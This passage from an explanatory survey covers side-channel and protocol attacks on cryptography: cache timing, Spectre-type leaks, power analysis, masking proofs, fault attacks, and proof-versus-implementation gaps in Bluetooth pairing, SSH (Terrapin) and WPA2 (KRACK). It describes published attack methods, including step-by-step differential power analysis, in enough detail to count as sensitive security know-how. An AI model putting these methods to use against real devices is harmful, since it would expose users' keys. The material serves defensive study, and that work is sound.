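OpenSSL already offered blinding as an option, but common web server software did not turn it on. Blinding slows RSA by 2 to 10%, and OpenSSL made it the default after the attack. Brumley and Boneh warned developers against relying on tests to show that code was safe. Adding six do-nothing instructions to a test program changed the sign of the timing difference for one bit, because it moved the library's code in memory.

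### Secrets in the cache

Fast AES software used to look up values in tables, at positions that depended on the key. Modern processors keep recently used data in a cache, a small memory that is much faster than main memory, so a lookup takes less time if the entry is already in the cache.

In *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (2004), Bernstein used this to recover keys. In the first round of AES, the software looks up the position k ⊕ m, where k is a byte of the key and m is a byte of the input. The attacker first experiments with known keys on a computer with the same processor and software, and might find that encryption is slowest on average when k ⊕ m is 8. If the victim's computer is slowest when m is 147, then k is probably 147 ⊕ 8 = 155. The full attack used about 190 million timings of a server that Bernstein set up to report its own precise times. In a mailing-list message, *AES cache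 timing attack* (2005), Bernstein explained that the timings gave 105 of the 128 key bits, leaving 2²³ keys, about eight million, to try one by one.

An attacker who can run a program on the same machine needs far less data. The program fills the cache with its own data, waits for the victim to encrypt something, and then checks which of that data has been displaced. Dag Arne Osvik, Adi Shamir and Eran Tromer used cache measurements to recover a Linux disk-encryption key in 65 milliseconds, according to Peter Schwabe's lecture *Timing Attacks and Countermeasures* (2016).

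### How the constant-time rules grew

Programmers now defend against timing attacks with constant-time code, which follows three rules:

1. Secrets must not affect which instructions run.
2. Secrets must not affect which memory addresses the program uses.
3. Secrets must not go into instructions whose running time depends on their inputs.

Code that follows these rules can take a different time on every run, as long as the differences do not depend on the secrets.

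*SoK: The Constant Time Model* (Billy Bob Brumley, 2026) traces how the rules developed. (David Brumley, who co-authored the 2003 attack, is a different person.) The earliest formal version, from 2004–2005, was the program counter model, in which the attacker sees the sequence of instructions a program executes but not the data addresses it uses. This suited smart cards without caches, where every table lookup took the same time. The model's designers acknowledged that caches, variable-time instructions and speculation could break it on other processors, and attackers later exploited all three.

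The cache attacks on AES, and a similar one by Colin Percival on RSA, led cryptographers to add memory addresses to what the attacker can see. Caches handle memory in lines, typically of 64 bytes, and Intel preferred a looser rule that allowed secrets to affect which part of a line a program read. Percival, Bernstein and Osvik's group had all warned against this. In 2016 *CacheBleed*, by Yarom, Genkin and Heninger, attacked Intel's own countermeasure to Percival's attack, which OpenSSL used. The attack detected reads within a line through tiny delays and recovered 2,048-bit and 4,096-bit RSA keys after observing 16,000 operations.

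The rule about instructions came from the same period. Bernstein's 2006 design for Curve25519, a widely used key-exchange method, avoided instructions whose timing depends on their inputs. On some older ARM chips, for example, a multiplication takes between two and five processor cycles, depending on how many leading zero bytes a number has. Division time also varies on many processors, and the KyberSlash attacks later exploited this in post-quantum software.

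All three rules describe instructions that the program is supposed to execute. Spectre, an attack published by Paul Kocher and colleagues in 2018, exploits instructions that the processor executes by mistake. When a processor reaches a branch whose condition is not yet known, it predicts the outcome and starts executing the instructions that would follow. If the prediction was wrong, it discards the results, but the cache keeps traces of the memory it accessed. Guanciale gives the example of a program that checks whether a position lies inside table A, reads the entry there, and uses that entry as a position in table B. An attacker who supplies a position outside A can make the processor read a secret before the check finishes, then load a part of B that depends on the secret. The source code appears safe because the check forbids both reads. Researchers have since defined stricter versions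 of constant time that also cover mispredicted instructions.

Guanciale's group also tested whether a model of what attackers can see matched a real processor. They generated pairs of program states that were indistinguishable under the model and looked for differences in the cache of a Raspberry Pi 3, a small computer reputed to be immune to Spectre. In 16,000 tests of 600 programs, they found two mismatches. When they used a more detailed model to choose the tests, they found 3,971. The processor resisted the original Spectre attack but leaked information through a related form of speculation.

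Hertzbleed, which Yingchen Wang, Riccardo Paccagnella and colleagues published in 2022, works even if the instructions and addresses are identical on every run. Many processors lower their clock speed when they draw too much power, and power use depends partly on the data. The same number of cycles can therefore take longer for some secrets than for others. The researchers used this to extract keys remotely from two constant-time implementations of SIKE, a post-quantum scheme. Preventing the leak requires dealing with power consumption, which none of the three rules covers.

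GoFetch, from 2024, exploits a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors, which loads data before a program requests it. The prefetcher scans values in memory and, if one looks like an address, loads whatever is stored there. An attacker can choose inputs so that an intermediate value looks like an address only if a guess about the key is correct, then check the cache to see whether the load happened. Boru Chen and colleagues recovered keys from constant-time code for RSA, Diffie-Hellman and two post-quantum schemes, because the processor used secrets as addresses even though the programs never did. Software can switch off the prefetcher on the M3, but not in the same way on the M1 or M2.

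### Compilers that put the branches back

Constant-time code also has to survive compilation. Suppose a program must pick x if a secret bit is 1 and y if it is 0. An ordinary "if" would create a branch, so programmers turn the bit into a mask, a string of all ones or all zeros, and compute

(x AND mask) OR (y AND NOT mask)

The unwanted value becomes zero and the other one remains, with no branch. But when LLVM, a widely used compiler system, simplifies arithmetic to optimise a program, it can replace this formula with a general instruction to select x or y. A later step translates that instruction for the target processor. On 64-bit Intel and AMD processors the result may be a conditional move, which needs no branch, while on RISC-V processors it may be a branch on the secret bit. This does not count as a compiler bug, because a compiler only has to preserve a program's results, and the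 C language definition does not cover running time.

In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) measured how often compilers introduce such leaks. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six types of processor, using many versions of the two main open-source compilers, LLVM and GCC. They ran the programs in an emulator with different secret keys, keeping everything else fixed, and compared the instructions executed and the memory addresses accessed. After filtering out leaks already in the source code, they found secret-dependent branches in 429 of 5,716 compiled libraries (7.5%) and secret-dependent memory accesses in 368 (6.4%).

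These percentages describe the combinations tested in the experiment, not software in everyday use. Common processor types had fewer problems than rarer ones. Some of the leaks may be useless to an attacker, but the method can also miss leaks that appear only for unusual keys. Newer compilers seemed to introduce more leaks than older ones, and turning off optimisation reduced the number of leaks but did not eliminate them.

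HACL* was one of the affected libraries, although its developers had formally verified that its source code contained no such leaks. LLVM versions 13 to 15 turned one of the library's selections into a branch when compiling for RISC-V and 32-bit Intel-type processors, at every optimisation level except the lowest. Almeida and colleagues had avoided this problem in their TLS work by extending the proof to the compiled program.

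In 2016 Thierry Kaufmann and colleagues found that Microsoft's compiler had added a branch to a constant-time implementation of Curve25519, and they described how to recover the whole private key from the resulting variation in running time.

### What developers check

In 2022 Jan Jancar and colleagues published a survey of 44 developers of 27 open-source cryptographic libraries. The developers knew about timing attacks and how damaging they can be, but often prioritised other work because protecting their code seemed to require so much time and effort. Schneider and colleagues, drawing on the survey, describe the usual practice as writing source code carefully and occasionally spot-checking the compiled program. Developers also knew, and feared, that compilers could undo their precautions.

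Tools such as dudect and TIMECOP check code for timing leaks systematically. Dudect runs a function many times on two classes of input and tests whether the timings differ. It needs no model of the processor, but it cannot locate a leak and may need millions of measurements to detect a small one. TIMECOP adapts a debugging tool that normally reports when a program's behaviour depends on uninitialised memory, which is memory the program never gave a value. It marks the secrets as uninitialised, so the debugging tool reports any branch or memory address that depends on them. Because TIMECOP examines the compiled program, it can catch leaks that the compiler introduced.

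In 2024 Marcel Fourné and colleagues asked 24 graduate students and postgraduates to try six such tools. All six had problems that prevented effective use, including poor documentation, difficult installation and unclear output. LLVM's developers have since added a way for programmers to mark selections that must stay constant-time. Billy Bob Brumley considers it fragile because it covers few cases and only works if programmers remember to use it.

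Developers also have to decide which leaks to treat as vulnerabilities. Since 2019 OpenSSL has not issued security bulletins for attacks that require running a program on the same physical machine, which excludes most cache attacks. BoringSSL, Google's offshoot of OpenSSL, is meant to resist local attackers too. Billy Bob Brumley nevertheless found that the code for loading private keys from files leaked more in BoringSSL than in OpenSSL. For one common type of key, the standard requires 48 bytes, with zeros added in front of smaller numbers. Both libraries also accept files that leave out the zeros, and shorter keys load faster. About 10 timings were enough to conclude that a BoringSSL key was more likely than not to be short, compared with about 1,000 for OpenSSL.

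The leak has little practical value. Only about one key in 256 is short, so an attacker could assume that a key is short without using the leak and be right that often. BoringSSL's developers acknowledged the leak but left the code unchanged, because their constant-time guarantee covers only inputs of a fixed length, and rejecting short keys might have broken systems that still use them.

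## How does power consumption reveal a key, and can a proof cover it?

Constant-time code prevents a program's running time from revealing the key, but an attacker who holds the device can also measure its power consumption. This matters for smart cards, passports and security keys, which must protect their secrets even if stolen. A chip's transistors draw current when they switch, so its power consumption depends on the instructions it runs and the data it handles. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun showed in *Differential Power Analysis* (1999) how to recover keys from these variations, which they had already done for almost 50 products.

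### Reading a power trace

To measure the current, the attacker puts a small resistor in the chip's power line and records the voltage across it. The recording of one cryptographic operation is called a trace. Sampling a one-millisecond operation five million times a second gives a trace of 5,000 points. In 1999 suitable equipment cost less than $400.

In simple power analysis, the attacker reads secrets directly from a power trace. Kocher and colleagues recorded a smart card running DES, the encryption standard that AES later replaced. They could see all 16 rounds of the cipher and the clock cycle in which the card took or skipped a jump. If a device uses square-and-multiply and its multiplications look different from its squarings in the trace, the attacker can read the secret exponent bit by bit. Code that never branches on a secret removes most of these patterns, but some processors draw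 visibly different amounts of power for different data even when running the same instructions.

### Guessing one byte at a time

Differential power analysis uses statistics to find effects that are too small to see in a single trace. Kocher and colleagues demonstrated it on DES. Brkić, in *Power Analysis Attacks 101*, a hardware developer's introduction, describes how to find a key one byte at a time. In AES, the target is the table lookup that Bernstein's cache attack also used, at position k ⊕ m for key byte k and message byte m. The table is public, so the attack goes as follows:

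1. Record traces while the chip encrypts many different known messages.
2. Guess a value for the first key byte.
3. For each message, calculate the table output that this guess implies and note one of its bits.
4. Sort the traces into two groups according to this predicted bit, average each group, and subtract one average from the other.
5. Repeat for the other 255 guesses, then for the other 15 key bytes.

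A wrong guess predicts the bit correctly only about half the time, so it sorts the traces almost at random and the two averages come out nearly the same. The right guess separates the traces in which the bit was 1 from those in which it was 0, so the difference between the averages has a spike at the moment the chip handled that bit. In one experiment with 10,000 traces, a single bit changed the current by about 40 microamps. This was several times smaller than the normal variation at that point, but it stood out clearly after averaging.

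A refinement from 2004 uses the Hamming weight, which is the number of 1s in a byte. Many chips draw more power the more 1s they handle, so the attacker predicts the weight of the whole table output and checks which guess correlates best with the measured power. Suppose the key byte is 2b in hexadecimal:

| Message byte | Table output if the key byte is 2b (number of 1s) | Table output if the key byte is 00 (number of 1s) |
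|---|---|---|
| 00 | f1 (5) | 63 (4) |
| 01 | e5 (5) | 7c (5) |
| 02 | a5 (4) | 77 (6) |
| 03 | 34 (3) | 7b (6) |

If the power falls from the first message to the last, that pattern fits the key guess 2b but not 00. Many other guesses would also fit four messages, so a real attack needs more messages.

The traces confirm each of the key's 16 bytes separately, so finding the whole key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 tests on the same set of traces instead of 2¹²⁸. Like the timing attacks on RSA, this attack leaves the underlying hardness assumption intact.

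Shielding and added noise only increase the number of measurements an attacker needs, as random delays do against timing attacks. Kocher and colleagues wanted designers to state how much information a device may leak, choose cryptography that stays secure despite that leak, and have reviewers check that the finished device stays within the limit. The security model would then include the leak.

### Splitting every secret

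The main defence is masking, which two groups proposed in 1999. It splits each secret value into random shares so that no single measured value depends on the secret. To mask a secret bit b with two shares, the chip picks a random bit b₁ and sets b₂ = b ⊕ b₁. If b is 0, the shares are 00 or 11, and if b is 1, they are 01 or 10. Each share is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever b is, so averaging measurements of one share reveals nothing about b.

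An attacker can still combine measurements of both shares, but this also combines their noise. One of the two groups, Suresh Chari and colleagues, showed that the number of noisy measurements needed to recover the bit grows exponentially with the number of shares. In *DES and Differential Power Analysis*, the other group, Goubin and Patarin, claimed provable resistance only in what they called a local and restricted sense.

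The chip also has to calculate with the shares without ever putting them back together. This is easy for XOR, which works on each share separately. It is harder for AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Writing AND as multiplication,

(x₁ ⊕ x₂)(y₁ ⊕ y₂) = x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂

The two middle terms mix shares from different positions, so the chip hides them with a fresh random bit r:

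z₁ = x₁y₁ ⊕ r

z₂ = x₂y₂ ⊕ ((r ⊕ x₁y₂) ⊕ x₂y₁)

Combining z₁ and z₂ cancels the two copies of r and leaves the right answer. The order of the brackets matters because if the program calculates x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ first, that single value depends on the secrets. It is always 0 when both secrets are 0, but is 1 half the time when both secrets are 1. A compiler may reorder the calculation this way, just as it may add branches to constant-time code. *Fine-Grained Leakage Models & Verification of Software Masking* (Gourjon, 2022), a talk from the chip maker NXP, therefore recommends writing masked code in assembly language, which gives the programmer control over each instruction.

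### From exact probes to noisy measurements

In 2003 Yuval Ishai, Amit Sahai and David Wagner introduced the probing model, in which the attacker chooses up to t intermediate values and reads them exactly. A masked program is secure in this model if no set of t values reveals anything about the secrets. The two-share AND above is secure for t = 1. Ishai, Sahai and Wagner also showed how to turn any circuit into a masked one that is secure in this model.

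The probing model makes proofs manageable, but it does not look much like a power trace, which contains a little information about every value instead of complete information about a few. Attackers can also combine several measurements of the same share when a program uses it repeatedly. Emmanuel Prouff and Matthieu Rivain addressed this in 2013 with a noisy-leakage model for whole computations. In their model, the attacker gets a noisy measurement of the inputs to every elementary operation. The model limits how informative each measurement can be:

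δ = Δ(X ; X | measurement)

Here X is a random input and Δ is the statistical distance between two probability distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. δ is how far a measurement shifts the attacker's beliefs about X, averaged over possible measurements. It is 0 if the measurement reveals nothing.

Prouff and Rivain's proof needed one component that did not leak at all, and it did not cover attackers who combine the leak with known messages or ciphertexts. Duc, Dziembowski and Faust removed both restrictions in *Unifying Leakage Models* (2014) by reducing the noisy model to the probing model.

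Suppose a measurement of a random bit is right 60% of the time. It shifts the attacker's beliefs from 50–50 to 60–40, so δ is 0.1. Suppose also that an oracle reveals the bit 20% of the time and otherwise reveals nothing. Someone with this oracle can imitate the measurement by reporting the bit when the oracle reveals it and tossing a coin when it does not. The report is right in 20% of cases plus half of the other 80%, which makes 60%. An attacker with the oracle can therefore do anything that an attacker with the noisy measurement can.

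In general, the oracle needs to reveal the value with probability at most δ times the number of possible values, which here is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2. If the noise in each operation is independent, the number of values the oracles reveal will almost certainly stay below some threshold t. A program that is secure against t exact probes is therefore also secure against sufficiently noisy measurements of every operation. But an operation on two bytes has 65,536 possible inputs, so its measurements must be extremely noisy for this bound to be useful.

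### What real chips do to the assumptions

In *A Methodology to Achieve Provable Side-Channel Security in Real-World Implementations*, Belaïd, Cassiers and colleagues (2025) examine two physical assumptions behind these theorems. The first, data isolation, is that each operation leaks information only about its own inputs. The second, noise independence, is that the noise in one operation is unrelated to the noise in the others.

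Ordinary processors violate data isolation whenever they overwrite a register, a small storage slot for values in use. If the chip writes b₂ over b₁, the power it uses depends on how many bits change, which is the number of 1s in b₁ ⊕ b₂. Since b₁ ⊕ b₂ is the secret, a single point in the power trace depends on the secret, even though the program never calculates it.

Glitches cause a similar problem inside circuits. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output may switch back and forth before settling. The circuit's power consumption then depends on combinations of values that the designer meant to keep separate.

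Gourjon gives an example in which the same masked program, with the same proof, is secure on one processor and insecure on another. The program runs an XOR and then an AND. One processor has separate input ports for the two instructions. The other uses the same ports for both, so the inputs to the AND overwrite the inputs to the XOR, and the chip leaks information about each old value together with the new value that replaces it. Gourjon proposes writing a formal contract that specifies what each processor leaks, and checking programs against it. A programmer can then add an instruction that clears the shared ports between the two operations.

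The assumption that noise is independent is also doubtful, because measurements taken close together tend to have related errors. Duc and colleagues' simple proof relies on this assumption, which they acknowledged as a limitation carried over from Prouff and Rivain.

### Can anyone check a leakage assumption?

Koblitz and Menezes think it is hopeless to look for a formal model that covers side-channel attacks. They mainly criticise leakage resilience, a line of research whose theorems typically assume a limit on how much the attacker learns, such as half the bits of a private key. They ask how anyone could be sure that every attack stays below that limit, when leakage depends on how the device is built, how far away the attacker is and many other things outside the protocol. They expect such theorems to give practitioners a false sense of security. Leakage-resilient protocols also tend to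 be slower and more complicated, which gives attackers more to exploit. Koblitz and Menezes recommend dealing with side channels case by case.

Duc and colleagues accept that a fixed limit on leaked bits is hard to verify, which is partly why they preferred a noisy model. Engineers can at least measure noise, and Belaïd and colleagues did so on a common microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor, following the theory step by step.

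The researchers inserted dummy XORs on constant values to isolate operations from each other. Some pairs of operations needed three dummy XORs, and none needed more. They used six million traces per pair to test whether the leak from two successive operations was the sum of a part that depended on the first and a part that depended on the second. The dummy operations increased the number of instructions by a factor of 13 to 16. The researchers also divided related noise mathematically into independent portions, which leaves less noise to protect each operation.

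The chip had almost no noise. For XOR, δ was about 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a measurement nearly revealed the inputs. None of the masking schemes with proofs in the relevant model guaranteed any security on this chip. The researchers also calculated how many operations a guarantee would require on a noisier device. An unmasked AES encryption took about 4,800 elementary operations in their design. A masked version with 128-bit security needed 4.33 billion, and even then a worst-case measure of the leak had to be below 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion.

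These figures do not show how easily an attacker could break a masked chip. Belaïd and colleagues attribute part of the overhead to loose proofs, which demand more noise and more shares than the best known attacks seem to justify. They also expect better results from specialised hardware with built-in noise generators. Koblitz and Menezes go too far in calling the project hopeless, because a leakage assumption that engineers can test, and find false, is more useful than an arbitrary limit on leaked bits. But failing to find a dependence between operations does not prove that none exists, and the theory still gives no useful guarantee for an ordinary microcontroller.

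### Attackers who cause errors

An attacker with access to a device may also disturb it, for example with a brief change in voltage. Standard security models assume the device calculates correctly. In 1997 Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published an attack on RSA signatures that needs the device to make only one error. Many devices calculate each signature separately modulo the secret primes p and q, as did the OpenSSL software that Brumley and Boneh later attacked. If an error affects only the calculation modulo q, the correct and faulty signatures differ by a multiple of p.

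For example, if p = 11 and q = 7, the public number n is 77. If the correct signature is 30 and the faulty one is 52, they differ by 22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, which is one of the secret primes. A device can prevent this attack by checking each signature before releasing it.

A defence against one kind of attack can make another kind easier. Koblitz and Menezes describe devices that perform dummy steps so that the 0 bits and 1 bits of a key take the same time and power. An attacker can cause an error in one step and look at the output. If the output is still correct, the step was a dummy, and the key bit was 0.

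Rowhammer, which Yoongu Kim and colleagues described in 2014, causes errors without special equipment. If a program reads the same rows of main memory fast enough, electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows, which may belong to another program. In 2016 Kaveh Razavi and colleagues used Rowhammer to change a bit in another user's RSA public key on a shared machine. The altered number was easy to factor, so they could compute a matching private key and log in as that user.

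### What certification tests can miss

Manufacturers who sell security chips usually rely on laboratory testing rather than leakage theorems. Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues compare the two main testing systems in *A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies*. Under Common Criteria, an international scheme, an accredited laboratory tries known attacks, including those on a confidential list for smart cards, and rates each by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment required. The American standard FIPS 140-3 aims for cheaper tests. For symmetric encryption, it allows laboratories to look for statistical signs of leakage without attempting an attack.

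Such signs are easy to miss. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI published an AES program that combined two kinds of masking with a random order of operations. A preliminary assessment found no dependence on the data in up to 100,000 measurements. Olivier Bronchain and François-Xavier Standaert attacked the program with equipment worth a few thousand euros and defeated its defences one at a time. With fewer than 2,000 measurements, they reduced the 2¹²⁸ possible keys to fewer than 2³² (about four billion), few enough for a computer to search.

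The attackers had the source code and could see the random masks while learning how the chip leaked. Without these advantages, the attack would have been much harder. Azouaoui and colleagues nevertheless recommend starting an evaluation with the strongest possible attacker, then working out how much harder the attack becomes as each advantage is removed.

Certification also missed a flaw in chips from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. Roche (2024) found in *EUCLEAK* that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. It affected ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme. Each ECDSA signature uses a fresh nonce that must stay secret, because anyone who learns it can calculate the private key from the signature.

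To produce a signature, the chip must calculate the inverse of the nonce, which is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by the nonce modulo a public number. Infineon's software did this with the extended Euclidean algorithm, a series of divisions whose timing depended on the numbers involved. The software first blinded the nonce by multiplying it by a random number, but that random number was too short to protect the nonce.

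Roche worked out the details on a programmable smart card with a similar chip, then recovered a key from a YubiKey 5Ci, a device for logging in to websites. The attacker has to open the device and hold an electromagnetic probe over the chip for a few minutes while it signs. The later analysis took about 24 hours, and Roche estimated that better software could cut this to under an hour. The attacker can then make a working copy of the login credential.

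Nobody had published a side-channel attack on this version of the algorithm before. Roche quotes a 2020 paper that considered this version safe for that reason but acknowledged that its resistance was an open question. Roche suspects that the flaw affects every Infineon security chip that uses the company's cryptographic library, possibly including chips in passports and cryptocurrency wallets, but did not test those products.

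Infineon has since developed a fix. YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable, according to *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025), which describes another team's effort to reproduce the attack. Owners of older YubiKeys cannot update the firmware, but Roche still advises them to keep using the devices because they protect against phishing, which requires no physical access.

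## What if the protocol in the proof is not the one in use?

Attackers can break a protocol without measuring time or power if its security proof describes a slightly different one. The difference can be as small as the starting value of a counter.

### Bluetooth and the missing coordinate

Two Bluetooth devices that have never met have to agree on a secret key over the air, a process called pairing. They use Diffie-Hellman key exchange on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points (x, y) satisfying

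y² = x³ + ax + b

with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. A rule for adding two points on the curve gives a third. Both devices know a starting point P. Alice's device picks a secret number s and sends the point A = sP, which is P added to itself s times. Bob's picks t and sends B = tP. Alice's device then computes sB and Bob's computes tA. Both results equal stP, and its x-coordinate becomes the key.

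An attacker between the devices could replace A and B with other points. To detect this, each device in numeric comparison mode calculates a six-digit number from the public points and two fresh nonces, and the owner checks that the two numbers match. The Bluetooth specification was meant to limit an attacker's chance of success to one in a million.

In 2009 Lindell's *Comparison-Based Key Exchange and the Security of the Numeric Comparison Mode* proved this mode secure under suitable assumptions about its cryptographic functions. Koblitz and Menezes explain that the proof treated the curve as an abstract group, whose elements have no coordinates. The devices in the proof therefore hash the whole of A and B, while real devices hashed only the x-coordinates.

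*Breaking the Bluetooth Pairing* (Biham and Neumann, 2019) showed that an attacker can exploit this by changing both y-coordinates to zero in transit. As an example with small numbers and no modulus, suppose the curve is y² = x³ − 3x + 22 and Alice's device sends the point (−3, 2). The attacker changes this to (−3, 0), which lies on a different curve, y² = x³ − 3x + 18. Bob's device does not detect the change, because the formulas for adding points never use the curve's constant term.

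A point with y = 0 has a useful property for the attacker. Adding it to itself gives the "point at infinity", which plays the role of zero. An even number of copies therefore adds up to infinity, and an odd number adds up to the point itself. If A′ and B′ are the altered points, there are four equally likely outcomes:

| Alice's secret s | Bob's secret t | Alice's result | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|---|
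| Even | Even | Infinity | Infinity |
| Even | Odd | Infinity | A′ |
| Odd | Even | B′ | Infinity |
| Odd | Odd | B′ | A′ |

In the first case, which occurs in 25% of runs, both devices derive their key from the point at infinity. The popular implementations all stored this point as (0, 0), so the attacker knows the key and only has to listen from then on. An attacker who also intercepts the later messages that confirm the key, and keeps relaying traffic afterwards, succeeds in 50% of runs, and the pairing fails in the rest.

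Lindell's version would have exposed this attack, because Alice's device would hash its own A and the altered B′, while Bob's would hash A′ and its own B. With different inputs, the six-digit numbers would match only about once in a million attempts. In the real protocol, both devices hash the same two x-coordinates, which the attacker has not changed, so the numbers match.

Devices can prevent the attack by checking that each incoming point satisfies the curve equation. The specification had listed this check, but only as one of three optional precautions against an older attack that steals a device's private key. Most manufacturers had instead chosen to change the private key regularly, which does not stop the new attack. Rejecting points with y = 0 is not enough either, because an attacker can construct other points for which four copies add up to the point at infinity. Manufacturers issued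 patches, and the Bluetooth specification changed.

Biham and Neumann simulated the attack with a modified USB dongle that altered the coordinates itself, instead of intercepting radio signals between two victims, which is difficult with Bluetooth. But the flaw was in ordinary products, including chips from Qualcomm, Broadcom and Intel.

Fischlin and Sanina, in *Cryptographic Analysis of the Bluetooth Secure Connection Protocol Suite*, point out a second mismatch. Lindell's proof identifies each session by its public points and assumes they are new each time, but the standard lets devices reuse them. Proofs about a single mode also don't cover attacks that combine modes. In one such attack, the first device displays a number for comparison while the second asks the user to type in a passkey. The user types the first device's number into the second, and both devices end up paired with the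 attacker. Because of attacks like this, nobody can prove that the full set of Bluetooth modes authenticates devices. Fischlin and Sanina instead proved the weaker guarantee that if no attacker interferes with the first pairing, later connections between the same devices are secure.

### SSH and the encrypted length

In 2002 Mihir Bellare, Tadayoshi Kohno and Chanathip Namprempre analysed the encryption in SSH, the remote-login protocol. They found a theoretical weakness in the standard and proved that several slightly modified versions were secure against chosen-ciphertext attacks. One of these used CBC with a fresh random starting value and random padding for every packet.

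The model in the proof has no length field, and decryption takes a complete ciphertext and returns either a message or a single error symbol. In real SSH, the first four bytes of a packet give its length, and SSH encrypts them. The server therefore has to decrypt the first block to read the length, then wait for that much data before it can check the MAC.

Albrecht, Paterson and Watson, in *Plaintext Recovery Attacks Against SSH* (2009), turned this procedure into an oracle. The attacker copies a ciphertext block C from earlier in the session and sends it as the start of a new packet. The server decrypts it and treats the first 32 bits as a length. The attacker then sends random data, one block at a time, until the server reports a MAC error. The amount of data sent reveals the length. If V is the last ciphertext block before the forgery and C′ is the block that originally came before C,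 then

original plaintext = (what the server decrypted) ⊕ V ⊕ C′

The attacker can see V and C′, and so learns 32 bits of the original message.

OpenSSH, the dominant SSH software, happened to make the attack harder by rejecting lengths above 2¹⁸ bytes. A random 32-bit number passes that check with probability 2¹⁸/2³² = 2⁻¹⁴, or one in 16,384. Since a number this small starts with 14 zero bits, passing the check reveals 14 bits of plaintext. A second check required the packet to fill a whole number of 16-byte blocks, which reduced the chance of passing both to 2⁻¹⁸, about one in 262,000. An attacker who passes both checks can recover all 32 bits.

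Each attempt ends the connection, so the attack is most useful against programs that reconnect automatically and send the same secret each time. An attacker can recover 32 bits from such a program in at most 16,400 connections. Albrecht and colleagues recovered 14 bits several times from an unmodified server. They demonstrated the 32-bit attack only on a server they had altered to pass the length check more often, which saved time but did not create the flaw. They also showed that the attack would work against the proven version of CBC if OpenSSH implemented that version in the obvious way.

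OpenSSH first made the two length errors look the same, which stopped the 14-bit attack but not the 32-bit one. Version 5.2 added further countermeasures. To repair the theory as well, Paterson and Watson (2010), in *Plaintext-Dependent Decryption*, built a model based on the SSH specification and on how OpenSSH actually behaves, including how it collects incoming data until a packet is complete. They proved that SSH with counter mode is secure in this model.

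### Terrapin and the counter that did not start at zero

SSH later gained new encryption modes, partly in response to the 2009 attack. In 2016 Martin Albrecht, Jean Paul Degabriele and colleagues published security proofs for several of them. In 2023 Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk reported in *Terrapin Attack* that an attacker could delete messages from the start of an encrypted SSH connection without either side noticing.

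Each side of an SSH connection counts the packets it sends and receives. Most modes include this count in the calculation of the authentication tag, so that a missing packet makes the next tag wrong. The proofs set both counters to zero when encryption begins. In SSH, the counters start with the connection itself and carry on through the unencrypted handshake, the exchange of messages that sets up the keys. The server signs only selected parts of the handshake. SSH also has an IGNORE message, which the receiver must accept at any time and discard. An attacker can insert one during the handshake:

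| Event | Packets the server has sent | Packets the client has received |
|---|---|---|
| Part-way through the handshake | 2 | 2 |
| Attacker inserts an IGNORE message | 2 | 3 |
| Server sends its last unencrypted message | 3 | 4 |
| Server sends its first encrypted message, which the attacker deletes | 4 | 4 |

The counters match again, so the client accepts the second encrypted message as if it were the first.

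Readers could easily miss the assumption that the counters start at zero, because the 2016 paper left out the pseudocode that contains it. The missing details appeared in a co-author's thesis four years later. The 2002 proof made the same assumption. In 2015 Cédric Fournet warned of a similar attack on a draft of TLS 1.3, and its designers went back to resetting the counters.

In the most widely applicable version of Terrapin, the attacker deletes a message that lists the server's optional features. This can make the client use weaker signature algorithms for login, or turn off a defence in OpenSSH 9.5 that hides the timing of keystrokes. In the most serious version, the victim logs into the attacker's account on the same server, but this also requires a bug in one library, AsyncSSH. The conditions for the basic attack were common. Of 15 million servers, 71.6% supported a vulnerable mode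 and 63.2% listed one as their first choice.

The attack works perfectly against ChaCha20-Poly1305, a fast authenticated cipher. The cipher itself is not flawed, but SSH gave it a counter that attackers could influence. AES-GCM was not vulnerable because it keeps a separate counter, whose starting value comes from the secret key. Encrypting first and then authenticating, the order that Krawczyk's theorem supports, was vulnerable, though often hard to exploit. SSH's original method, which encrypts and authenticates the plaintext separately, was not vulnerable, because deleting a packet garbles the next one and its MAC check then fails.

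OpenSSH's repair, called "strict kex", ends the connection if an unexpected message arrives during the first handshake, and resets the counters when encryption begins. It changes the protocol to match the proofs, but works only if both sides support it. By February 2024, 28 suppliers had adopted it. *SSH Strict KEX extension* (Miller, 2025) is a draft internet standard for it.

*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026), by the team that discovered Terrapin, extends the theory to let the attacker choose the starting value of the counters, and analyses eight SSH modes. Four of them fail even if the attacker sees only ciphertexts. AES-GCM remains secure even if the attacker also chooses the messages. The original CBC method fails in that case, but the attack succeeds with probability of only about 2⁻⁷², too low to matter in practice.

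### Wi-Fi and the key installed twice

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the access point already share a secret, usually derived from the network password. They use it in a four-message handshake to create a fresh session key:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The device replies with its own random number. Both sides can now calculate the session key.
3. The access point shows that it has the key and tells the device to start using it.
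4. The device acknowledges this and installs the key.

In 2005 Changhua He, Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proved that this handshake authenticates both sides and keeps the session key secret. Their proof did not model how the device installs the key or what happens if it installs the same key twice.

Radio messages often get lost, so the access point repeats message 3 if message 4 does not arrive. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens published KRACK (key reinstallation attack), in which the attacker blocks message 4 to force this repetition. On receiving message 3 again, the device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter, which serves as the nonce for encryption. WPA2 normally encrypts with counter mode, so two packets with the same key and nonce get the same stream of pseudorandom bits, and

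C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

An attacker who knows or can guess one packet can then read the other.

Vanhoef and Piessens noted that KRACK does not violate the proved properties, because the attacker neither learns the session key nor impersonates anyone. Jakob Jonsson's separate security proof for the encryption mode required that nonces never repeat. No theorem covered installing the key, the step that connects the handshake to the encryption.

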